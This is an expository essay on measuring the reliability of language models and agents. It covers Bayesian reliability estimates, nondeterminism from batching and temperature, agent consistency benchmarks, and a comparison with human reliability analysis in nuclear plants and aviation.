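Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, do not supply this profile. A model that answers 95 percent of a benchmark correctly has a failure rate of 5 percent on that mixture of questions, but its users may ask a very different mixture. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap. It defines a model's reliability as the probability that the model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated usage profile.

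Their method divides tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and then into narrower groups, such as coding in Python and coding in C++. It can use results in one programming language to inform the estimate for another, but it treats law and coding as independent. It then weights each estimate by how often users ask for that kind of task. If a model fails on 0.5 percent of coding tasks and 5 percent of legal ones, a company that uses it for coding 80 percent of the time and for legal work the rest can expect a failure rate of 1.4 percent. A company that splits its requests evenly between the two can expect 2.75 percent.

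Bayesian statistics combines test results with a prior, a probability distribution that represents beliefs held before testing. The "imprecise" part concerns the prior, since experts may disagree about which one is reasonable. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a set of priors and report the range of answers.

In a simplified example, a pessimist starts as if the model had already failed on one task out of two, and an optimist as if it had failed on one out of 200. The model then completes 100 tasks without a failure. The pessimist estimates a failure probability of 1 in 102 and the optimist 1 in 300, so a report should give the range from 0.33 to 0.98 percent. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the estimates would be 1 in 10,002 and 1 in 10,200, and the disagreement would hardly matter.

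This answers part of Khlaaf's objection by showing how to quantify a language model's failures for a stated use without overstating the certainty of the evidence. But the method assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say it does not suit agents, because an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. Daniels and Tudor's counter is a small example of the same problem.

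### Shaw's case for sufficient correctness

A failure probability is useful only if somebody decides how low it has to be. Shaw thinks software engineers have often avoided that decision because they still feel they ought to prove their programs correct, even though they seldom do. Her alternative is "sufficient correctness", which means the software is good enough for its purpose. She wants developers to decide how much confidence each important property needs, then find the cheapest combination of methods that will provide it.

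In Shaw's account, a program should meet a higher standard of reliability when its failure could do more harm, and when more of the work is automated, because a person is then less likely to notice trouble and step in. A program that suggests a refund to a clerk can therefore be less reliable than one that pays the money itself. Shaw warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, so a program that was once reliable enough may no longer be, even if its failure rate never changes.

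Shaw's example of misplaced confidence is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. The security company sent its customers a new configuration file, and a flaw in the file crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines. In her paraphrase of the company's initial analysis, it had validated the code in February, the code had worked for months, and the company had released only data that night. Those months were evidence that the software could handle the inputs it had received until then. The new file was a different input, and millions of machines received it at almost the same time.

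Shaw proposes that engineers keep a record for each important property, with its value, their confidence in that value and its source. The baggage program's record might include the airline's requirement of fewer than one wrong quote in 1,000, the 2,995 tests that support with 95 percent confidence that the program meets it, and an experienced clerk's doubts about routes with two stops. The entries need not be equally rigorous. Evidence about AI components would go into the same records as evidence about everything else.

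Despite this, Shaw distinguishes AI from earlier sources of uncertainty. In older systems, she writes, nondeterminism came from sources such as the physical properties of devices or variations in the input data. The statistical basis of language models is "of a different kind" because the model's results are themselves predictions. She calls these results "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, so any assurance about them can only be probabilistic.

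In Valiant's theory of learning, a learned rule is "probably approximately correct" if, with high probability, it makes few errors on inputs like those it learned from. The airline's test result has nearly the same form. With 95 percent confidence ("probably"), the program is wrong on fewer than one request in 1,000 ("approximately correct"), provided that future requests resemble those in the test. So for anyone who has only test results, a deterministic program is also probably approximately correct.

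The difference Shaw has in mind is clearer in how engineers can learn the values of *f*(*x*). They can read the airline's 24-hour refund rule and work out what it will do with any cancellation time. They cannot yet do this for a language model, so they have to estimate its failures from samples. Apart from small rounding differences, setting the temperature to zero would make every *f*(*x*) either 0 or 1, but engineers still would not know which requests would fail.

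## Why language models vary and how much it matters

A customer who asks a language model the same question on Monday and Friday may get different answers for several reasons. The software picks some tokens at random. The server may be busier on one day, which slightly changes the model's arithmetic. The company that runs the model may have updated it in between, and the customer may have worded the question differently. Users can often switch off the random picking, and engineers have recently learned how to cancel the effect of a busy server. Neither measure prevents differences caused by updates or rewording.

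### Random choices and temperature zero

A user can stop the random picking from changing the answer by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed, but some services withhold these controls. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, and reports an experiment on how much the variation matters. GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 requirements in three separate runs. Its success rate was close to 96 percent in every run, so any one of them would have been enough for someone who needed only that rate. For 33 of the requirements, it produced the same number of valid test cases each time, though not necessarily the same ones.

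Researchers noticed early on that setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that the programs ChatGPT wrote at temperature zero still varied, though less than those it wrote at the default setting of 1. The programs passed a similar share of tests at both settings. At the time, researchers could only guess at the cause of the remaining variation. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) describes stricter experiments that kept the seed, inputs and computing infrastructure the same. Accuracy on college mathematics questions still varied over 20 identical runs.

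### How other people's requests change an answer

A common explanation for this variation was that GPUs, the chips that run most language models, do thousands of calculations at once. If a GPU added the results in whatever order they finished, the rounding could differ from run to run.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that the order in which GPU calculations finish is usually not why a language model's output varies. GPU programs can add results in the order they finish, but the ones that compute a language model's next token normally don't. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

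The explanation that replaced it also begins with rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it cannot store enough digits to keep the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. In a less extreme example, Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true total was 0, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to 0.

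The order in which a language model adds numbers depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process many people's requests together in a batch because this uses the GPU more efficiently. With a large batch, the software can give each sum to a single core, one of the GPU's many processing units. With a small batch, giving each sum to one core would leave most cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add their subtotals.

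Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. A single core adds the first 4 and gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. The same thing happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If two cores share the work, one adds 1,000 and 4 and gets 1,000 after rounding, while the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. Their results add up to 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

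Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a large table, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, although each calculation gave the same result when repeated. A deterministic server can give a single user varying answers in the same way, because the answer depends on how much work other users give the server, though not on what they write.

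Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect. They matter when two next tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change can then reverse their ranking. If that happens, the software will pick a different token even at temperature zero, and everything after it may change too.

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab gave the large model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

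Both statements are true, so this difference is harmless, but others are not. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent. Each problem has one right answer, so the model was wrong at least once on each of those 33.

### The repair and its cost

The solution is to add the numbers in each calculation in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call batch invariance. This is hardest to do for attention, the step in which the model uses earlier text. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might divide them into four groups of 250 to use four cores, and choose a different number of groups when the load changes. Thinking Machines Lab instead set the group size at 256, so 1,000 tokens always make three groups of 256 and one of 232. With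 its modified software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The repair made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repaired version and 42 seconds with an improved version. Soon afterwards, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models.

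SGLang and its main open-source rival, vLLM, now both offer a repeatable mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that its mode is off by default and also works at temperatures above zero if the user supplies a seed.

Operators have had good reason to leave repeatable modes off. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing a repeatable answer could force a whole batch through slower calculations and cut the server's output by 56 percent. It suggests that this may be why people mostly used such modes for debugging and verification. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues tested larger models on several GPUs and found that each token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long in SGLang's repeatable mode as in its ordinary one, and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's.

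Much of this slowdown seems avoidable. Many fast methods of calculation are already batch-invariant, and results vary because the server switches between methods as the load changes. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, stops the switching and keeps the fast methods, so each token takes only 4 to 17 percent longer than usual. *BlockLock* (2026) reports a slowdown of 5.4 to 6.9 percent from a different approach, giving every batch the same shape. If these results hold up in ordinary use, speed will no longer be much of an argument against repeatable language models.

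The existing modes also do not always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested them by comparing the scores a model gives to every possible next token. vLLM's repeatable mode produced identical scores in every comparison for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches for another, Gemma 3 4B. In one set of tests that varied the batch, vLLM's scores matched in 193 of 296 comparisons with the mode on and 70 with it off. Mismatched scores do not necessarily change the text, but they mean users can't take the mode's name as a guarantee.

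Qin and colleagues built their own system, also called Vosti, with computer-checked proofs that the batch cannot affect a request's scores. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Qin and colleagues point out that the proofs do not show that the answers are correct.

So far, removing this variation has most clearly helped people who train models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, each answer is scored, and training adjusts the model to score higher. Usually one program generates the answers and another trains the model, and the training program has to recompute how likely each token was. Xin and colleagues found that with ordinary software, only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of the recomputed values matched the originals exactly. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's scores collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly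 when the two programs' values matched exactly, but also when the researchers left the mismatch in place and applied a statistical correction.

### Updates and rewording

A repeatable server gives the same answers only while the model, software and hardware are unchanged. An airline that rents a model from another company controls none of these. Rabanser and colleagues warn that providers update their models frequently, and that an update can make a model less consistent even if its average accuracy stays the same. They recommend rerunning reliability tests automatically and raising an alert when the results change.

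An update also weakens the evidence from the airline's earlier tests, as a repair to ordinary code would. But unlike a programmer who repairs a fault, a customer of an AI company may not know that anything has changed.

Rewording is a different problem because it changes the input. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that correctly books a flight "departing Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when another customer asks to leave on "Friday AM". Even a deterministic agent could make this error, since determinism guarantees the same output only for identical input, but the customers would reasonably expect the same result.

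### Measuring consistency in agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure these kinds of variation separately. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The second benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps.

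Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. The researchers also had another model paraphrase each task five times the way people really type, with abbreviations and typos. In further tests they made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, or changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

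Their measure of outcome consistency starts with *p*, the share of the five runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. The score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. The refund agent that approved three requests out of five would get (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 if approval was correct. An agent that succeeded four times would get 0.36, and one that succeeded every time would get 1.

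The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. At that point it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a measure of consistency:

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so a high score does not necessarily mean that an agent performs well. Five runs are also too few to fully show how erratic an agent is. An agent equally likely to succeed or fail on each run should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because four or five of the results would sometimes match by chance.

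All 15 models had only modest outcome consistency, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The consistency formula may also contribute, since a model that goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time becomes more useful but loses its perfect consistency score.

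Sensitivity to wording depended on the task. Most of the leading models handled paraphrased airline requests with little loss of accuracy, but several did much worse on paraphrased GAIA questions. An airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading may do no harm. An agent on the open web may search for the wrong thing and build on what it finds. Surprisingly, most models coped well when their tools broke, so rewording a question could hurt performance more than breaking a tool.

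The results for confidence were better. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were much better calibrated than older ones. But people can't use calibration alone to decide which answers to check. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of its tasks and reports 70 percent confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help anyone separate the good answers from the bad. Models' ability to separate them improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. An airline that wants to pass doubtful cases to its staff needs this ability more than calibration.

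Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Their overall score is a simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so the size of the gain depends partly on what they chose to include. The newest model they tested came out in May 2026, and the results may not hold for stronger models released since then.

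### Whether better models make the measure redundant

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks every time, so consistency is worth measuring separately as long as models make mistakes. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would always be right and therefore always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder tests.

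The objection has some force even when an agent's accuracy is well short of perfect. Under the formula, an agent with an average success rate of 60 percent can have a consistency score anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 95 percent the lowest possible score is (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81, and at 99 percent it is 0.96. Higher accuracy therefore raises the minimum outcome consistency, so measuring consistency separately adds less information.

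But a company that handles a million requests a year at 99 percent accuracy still has 10,000 failures, and it matters a great deal whether they all come from one kind of request that staff could handle instead. Benchmark accuracy is also a poor guide to how a model will respond to other wordings, or whether its confidence will fall when it is about to make a mistake. The reply is strongest for these measures.

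### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report whether a model solves a task at least once in *k* attempts, a measure called pass@*k*. A stricter measure, pass^*k*, asks whether it succeeds in all *k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and the chance of succeeding every time is *p*ᵏ. With five attempts, the two can be very far apart:

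| Agent | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60 percent of tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60 percent chance on every task | 99% | 8% |
| Has a 90 percent chance on every task | 99.999% | 59% |

The first two agents have the same average accuracy. The second looks far better on pass@5 and far worse on pass^5.

Which measure to use depends on whether someone can recognise a good answer. A hobbyist decompiling a video game can try five versions of a function and keep the one that matches the original bytes, so one success is enough. An airline that pays refunds automatically acts on every answer, including the wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. They think an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable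 acting alone.

In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson of Imperial College London applied both ideas to programming. They wrote 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or characters. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list. They filled in each template in 100 different ways, which should give versions of about equal difficulty. They gave every version to 22 models five times at temperature zero and five times at the default temperature, and tested all 1.32 million responses automatically.

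For each template, they recorded the share of versions that a model solved at least once and the share it solved all five times. No model solved every version of every template consistently. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their scores matter less than the kinds of failure the method can distinguish.

### Errors that repeatability removes and errors it preserves

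Fixing the seed does not, on average, reduce the number of errors that random choice causes. Program B in the previous section had a 1 percent chance of misquoting the baggage fee on each of 1,000 routes. If the seed and the wording of each route's question were fixed, B would give the same answer every time a customer asked about that route. It would then always be wrong on about ten routes and always right on the others, just like Program A. The airline could find the bad routes by testing every route once, but until it fixed them, its customers would receive about as many wrong quotes as before.

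Setting the temperature to zero, unlike fixing the seed, can change the number of errors. Suppose the model gives "approved" a probability of 0.6 and "denied" 0.4. If the customer is entitled to a refund, random choice is wrong 40 percent of the time and temperature zero is never wrong. If the customer is not entitled to one, temperature zero raises the error rate from 60 percent to 100 percent. Temperature zero therefore removes errors on requests the model usually gets right, but makes the model wrong every time on those it usually gets wrong.

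Honarvar and colleagues' results for GPT-4o show both kinds of request. The table sorts the 60 templates by what happened over the five attempts at each version:

| Result for the template | Default temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every version every time | 13 | 26 |
| Solved every version at least once, but not every time | 26 | 10 |
| Solved some versions, but never solved others | 19 | 21 |
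| Never solved any version | 2 | 3 |

At temperature zero, GPT-4o solved twice as many templates perfectly, and far fewer had occasional failures. But the number of templates with at least one version that it never solved rose from 21 to 24. Across all 22 models, temperature zero had little or no effect on average accuracy. It substantially improved consistent correctness for only seven of them, and GPT-4o's own gain was small by the study's statistical measure.

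The ten templates with occasional failures at temperature zero also show that the remaining variation can cause mistakes. One question asked for a function that finds every run of neighbouring numbers in a circular list whose product is −15. GPT-4o wrote a correct function four times and an incorrect one once. A fully repeatable server would have given the same function all five times, but nobody could have predicted whether it would be correct.

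Other failures had little to do with chance. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, to write a function that counts the parts of a table containing exactly 107 numbers. At its default temperature, it wrote five different programs, all correct. When they changed 107 to 111, it again wrote five different programs, all wrong. Fixing the seed to reproduce any one attempt at each task would still have produced a correct program for 107 and a faulty one for 111.

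## How engineers estimate the reliability of human operators

People, like language models, can respond differently to the same situation, and engineers have relied on human operators in nuclear plants and cockpits for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes one example in *The International HRA Empirical Study*. Licensed reactor crews in a simulator had to lower the pressure in a damaged cooling system, using the same equipment and written procedure. The fastest crew took 2 minutes 22 seconds, and the slowest took 16 minutes 26 seconds, including five minutes in a meeting about a faulty pump.

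Human reliability analysis is the practice of estimating how often crews will fail. Regulators want to know this, but they do not expect every crew to respond identically. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 included human mistakes in its estimates of accident risk, alongside failures of pumps and valves. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) then gave analysts a detailed method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

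### From a task to an error probability

An analyst using THERP breaks a task into separate actions and looks up an error probability for each. Suppose a task has three actions, with error probabilities of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.01, and any one error spoils it. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.986, so the task will fail about 1.4 percent of the time. The analyst then adjusts the figures for working conditions and for the chance that someone notices and corrects a mistake.

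SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC uses, divides a task into two parts. Diagnosis, which is working out what is wrong and what to do about it, has a nominal error probability of 0.01. Action, which is carrying out the decision, has one of 0.001. The analyst multiplies these numbers by factors for eight conditions: time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty and how the crew works together. High stress doubles the error probability, and barely enough time multiplies it by 10. Poor training multiplies it by 10 for diagnosis but only by 3 for action. Some factors are below 1; good training, for example, halves the error probability.

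One of the NRC's simulated emergencies involved a type of reactor whose hot water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. If that supply fails, the steam generators eventually boil dry and stop removing heat. The crew must then open relief valves and pump cold water straight into the reactor's cooling system, which engineers call bleed and feed. The procedure told crews to start when the water level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 percent. But the experimenters had made two of the three level gauges fail, so the crews would never see two low readings.

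Two analysts could reasonably rate the difficulty of this diagnosis differently:

| Condition | Severe ratings | Milder ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Misleading, × 50 | Poor, × 10 |
| Complexity | High, × 5 | Moderate, × 2 |
| Procedures | Poor, × 5 | Adequate, × 1 |
| All factors multiplied | 1,250 | 20 |
| Error probability | 0.93 | 0.20 |

The milder ratings give 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. The severe ones would give 0.01 × 1,250 = 12.5, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions make errors more likely, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. If *N* is the nominal error probability and *F* is the product of all the factors, then

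error probability = *NF* / (*N*(*F* − 1) + 1)

which gives 12.5 / 13.49 = 0.93. Adding 0.001 for carrying out the action hardly changes either result.

Seven of the ten crews whose results the NRC analysed failed to start bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry. The severe ratings were too pessimistic and the milder ones much too optimistic, although both came from the same table. The calculation still helps an engineer decide what to fix. With working gauges, the severe ratings would give a failure probability of 0.25 instead of 0.93. In a version of the emergency with working gauges, all ten crews started bleed and feed in time.

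### Why a second person is not an independent check

Nuclear plants and airlines often have one person check another's work. As with the airline's two components, the check helps much less if both people tend to make mistakes on the same occasions. Two people in the same room usually have the same information, and the second may also assume that the first is right.

The faulty gauges misled whole crews for this reason. Only one crew started bleed and feed in time because it had noticed that the gauges were wrong. Two others started it in time after accidentally raising the reactor pressure, which triggered a different instruction to start. In the crew that noticed, the supervisor was under stress and did not seem to take in an operator's warning that the water was low, which may have delayed the crew's response.

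THERP has five levels of dependence. The analyst chooses one by considering, for example, how close together two actions are in time and place, and how closely related they are. If *N* is the second person's ordinary error probability, a formula gives the error probability once the first person has erred. The table uses *N* = 0.01 for both people:

| Dependence | Second person's error probability after the first has erred | Both err, per 10,000 tasks |
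|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* = 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 = 0.0595 | about 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 = 0.151 | about 15 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 = 0.505 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 |

Each formula is a weighted average of *N* and 1, where 1 represents certain failure. The weight on certain failure is 5 percent for low dependence, about 14 percent for moderate dependence and 50 percent for high dependence. Dependence therefore limits the benefit of a better checker. Under low dependence, even a checker who erred only once in 10,000 times would have a 5 percent chance of missing the first person's error. Giving the checker a separate gauge would help more.

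Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that THERP's handbook gave no documented reason for these weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the mistakes of students who operated a simplified reactor simulator. They looked at successive actions by the same person, which THERP treats with the same formulas. In one pair of steps, five of 15 students failed the earlier step, and one of those five also failed the later one. That is a failure rate of 20 percent, compared with an assumed 0.1 percent for someone who had made no earlier mistake, so the weight on certain failure is about 20 percent. The weights in their eight published examples range from about 20 to 100 percent, all well above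 THERP's weight for low dependence.

These results are preliminary, and the assumed failure rate of 0.1 percent probably makes dependence look too strong. That rate comes from SPAR-H, but the students often failed. For another pair of steps, 53 percent of the students who failed the earlier step also failed the later one, which gives a weight of 53 percent. But a third of all students failed the later step, and using that rate as the baseline would lower the weight to (0.53 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 30 percent. Yang and Park avoided using the students' overall failure rates because earlier mistakes may already have raised them. All the estimates are imprecise because no more than two students failed both steps in any of the eight examples.

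### Testing the predictions against real crews

The NRC's international study was the first large test of whether these methods predict what crews do. Fourteen crews handled easy and difficult versions of two emergencies in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. One was the loss of water to the steam generators, and the other was a burst tube inside a steam generator, which lets radioactive water escape from the reactor's cooling system. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods, including THERP and SPAR-H, to predict how often crews would fail at 15 tasks. The people who assessed the predictions finished reviewing the analysts' work before they saw the crews' results.

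For a typical task in the burst-tube emergency, the predictions differed by a factor of about 100, even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest. In the other emergency, they differed by a factor of about 10. No method consistently overestimated the risk, which matters because regulators sometimes choose a simple method on the assumption that it will.

Many teams underestimated how difficult the hardest tasks would be. In the difficult version of the burst-tube emergency, the radiation detectors that normally help crews find the damaged steam generator had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the generator in time. Every crew failed at another task, for which one team had predicted a failure rate of 2.5 percent. Crews had to keep interpreting the situation as they worked through the steps of the procedure, but that team had assumed they would understand what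 was happening once they reached the right procedure.

The methods did better at ranking the tasks. For the burst-tube emergency, the teams' combined predictions mostly put the difficult tasks in the right order, though individual teams often did not. Some analysts also described quite accurately how crews would go wrong, but those who gave the most detailed descriptions did not necessarily make better numerical estimates.

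With so few crews, the study provided little evidence about rare errors. If none of ten crews fails at a task, the NRC's 90 percent interval for the failure probability runs from about 0.02 percent to 17 percent. Predictions of one failure in 1,000 and one in ten are both consistent with that result.

A later study at an American plant examined how much the analysts contributed to the disagreement. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report that nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams on each. Unlike the teams in the Halden study, they could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers. Four crews then went through the emergencies on the plant's simulator. All four failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest and none failed the other two, although only three crews attempted the easiest.

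The predictions agreed better this time. Estimates from teams using the same method usually differed by less than a factor of ten, and most teams ranked the tasks almost correctly. Visiting the plant may have helped, and some analysts had learned from the earlier study. But many still underestimated the hardest task. Liao and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to judgments that the methods leave to the analyst, such as how finely to divide a task, how much time each step takes and how severely to rate each condition.

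The NRC also found that teams with matching predictions sometimes gave quite different reasons for them. One team might expect crews to misunderstand the emergency, while another might expect them to understand it but carry out the response badly. The NRC concluded that such findings "call into question the general reliability of HRA methods". This is a serious weakness because preventing an error requires knowing its cause. Better gauges, for example, will not help an operator who reads the situation correctly but presses the wrong button.

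### Objections and replies

The data behind many published numbers for human reliability are thin or hard to trace. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that SPAR-H's main documents do not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. Most of them derive from THERP, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

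The NRC has tried to improve human reliability estimates with a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, which starts from the ways human thinking can fail and uses a compiled set of data on human error. The NRC also paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for the method's adjustments for working conditions. More data should help, but two analysts could still rate the same control room differently.

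An estimate can be useful even if it is wrong by a factor of ten. If analysts put a crew's chance of failure somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, and the plant can tolerate one failure in 1,000, the plant needs another safeguard even if the lowest figure is right. The estimate is much less useful if the plant can tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent, which falls inside that range. Leaving people out of the calculation would be worse in both cases, because that would mean assuming they never make mistakes.

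Another objection is that the methods concentrate on what people do wrong and give them too little credit for rescuing a situation. The seven crews that started bleed and feed too late still did so before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most teams had used THERP's dependence formulas, which raise the estimated probability of a failure when it follows another, and their predictions were too pessimistic. One team estimated a 31 percent chance that a late crew would also fail to start bleed and feed before core damage. At that rate, the chance of all seven crews recovering would have been only about 7 percent.

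Many analysts include recovery in their calculations, but its likelihood is hard to estimate. After the steam generators ran dry, the crews had new information and further instructions, so their earlier mistake was a poor guide to what they would do next. With a newer NRC model of dependence, analysts examine how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions, instead of relying on what the two actions have in common, such as the same crew or procedure. This seems better, although it requires the analyst to understand the emergency in much more detail.

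### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating as much of people's work as possible can backfire. A designer who distrusts operators will automate every task that can be automated and leave them with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The supposedly unreliable person therefore gets an arbitrary collection of the hardest jobs.

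Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching something that hardly ever goes wrong, and that they lose skills they seldom use. An automatic controller can also compensate for a developing problem, so that the operator learns of it only when the controller no longer can. The operator then has to take over in unusual conditions, with little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

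On June 1, 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew did not recover before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flew the aircraft.

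In January of the same year, birds had disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after it left New York. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. No automatic system on the aircraft could have chosen the river. A count of pilot errors would include the flight described above but not Flight 1549. An airline that removed its pilots because of that count would avoid their errors but also lose rescues like Sullenberger's.

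### How AI components differ from human operators

Human operators are a counterexample to the claim that a component must respond the same way every time to be used in a safety-critical system. Defenders of determinism can reply that nuclear plants also have automatic systems that can shut down a reactor without waiting for an operator, much as the argument's fifth step recommends. But the crews in the simulator had to decide for themselves when to start bleed and feed. Designers often leave the final decision to people in situations where a fixed rule might fail, such as when the gauges it depends on are wrong.

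Engineers accepted human variability because nothing else could do the work. That is no reason to accept it from a language model where an ordinary program would be enough. The airline from the earlier sections gains nothing by using a model to subtract one time from another. Comparing models with human operators is more relevant for jobs that a person would otherwise have to do, such as understanding a customer's complaint.

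Much of the method applies to those jobs. An analyst can divide a refund agent's work into finding the booking, reading the fare rules and sending the payment, then estimate how often the agent gets each step wrong. Rabanser and colleagues have already measured how some working conditions affect agents by rewording requests and making software tools fail. But the published factors for people do not apply to agents. The fact that high stress doubles reactor operators' error rate is no reason to think that whatever makes a model's task harder will double its error rate too.

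Reliability data are easier to collect for a model than for human operators. The NRC needed an international project to watch 14 crews, whereas an airline can give a model thousands of requests in an afternoon. That can be enough to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, but the airline has to test again whenever the supplier updates the model. People change much more slowly, so a study of how operators misread gauges in 1980 can still help someone designing a control room today.

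People's mistakes are also more familiar than a model's. People skip steps when somebody interrupts them, confuse similar switches and see what they expect to see. Designers know this, so they can put two dangerous switches far apart or give them different shapes. A model can fail in ways that would be very odd in a person. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, solved a programming problem but failed when the researchers changed 107 to 111. A manager who saw a human programmer solve the first version would reasonably expect them to solve the second.

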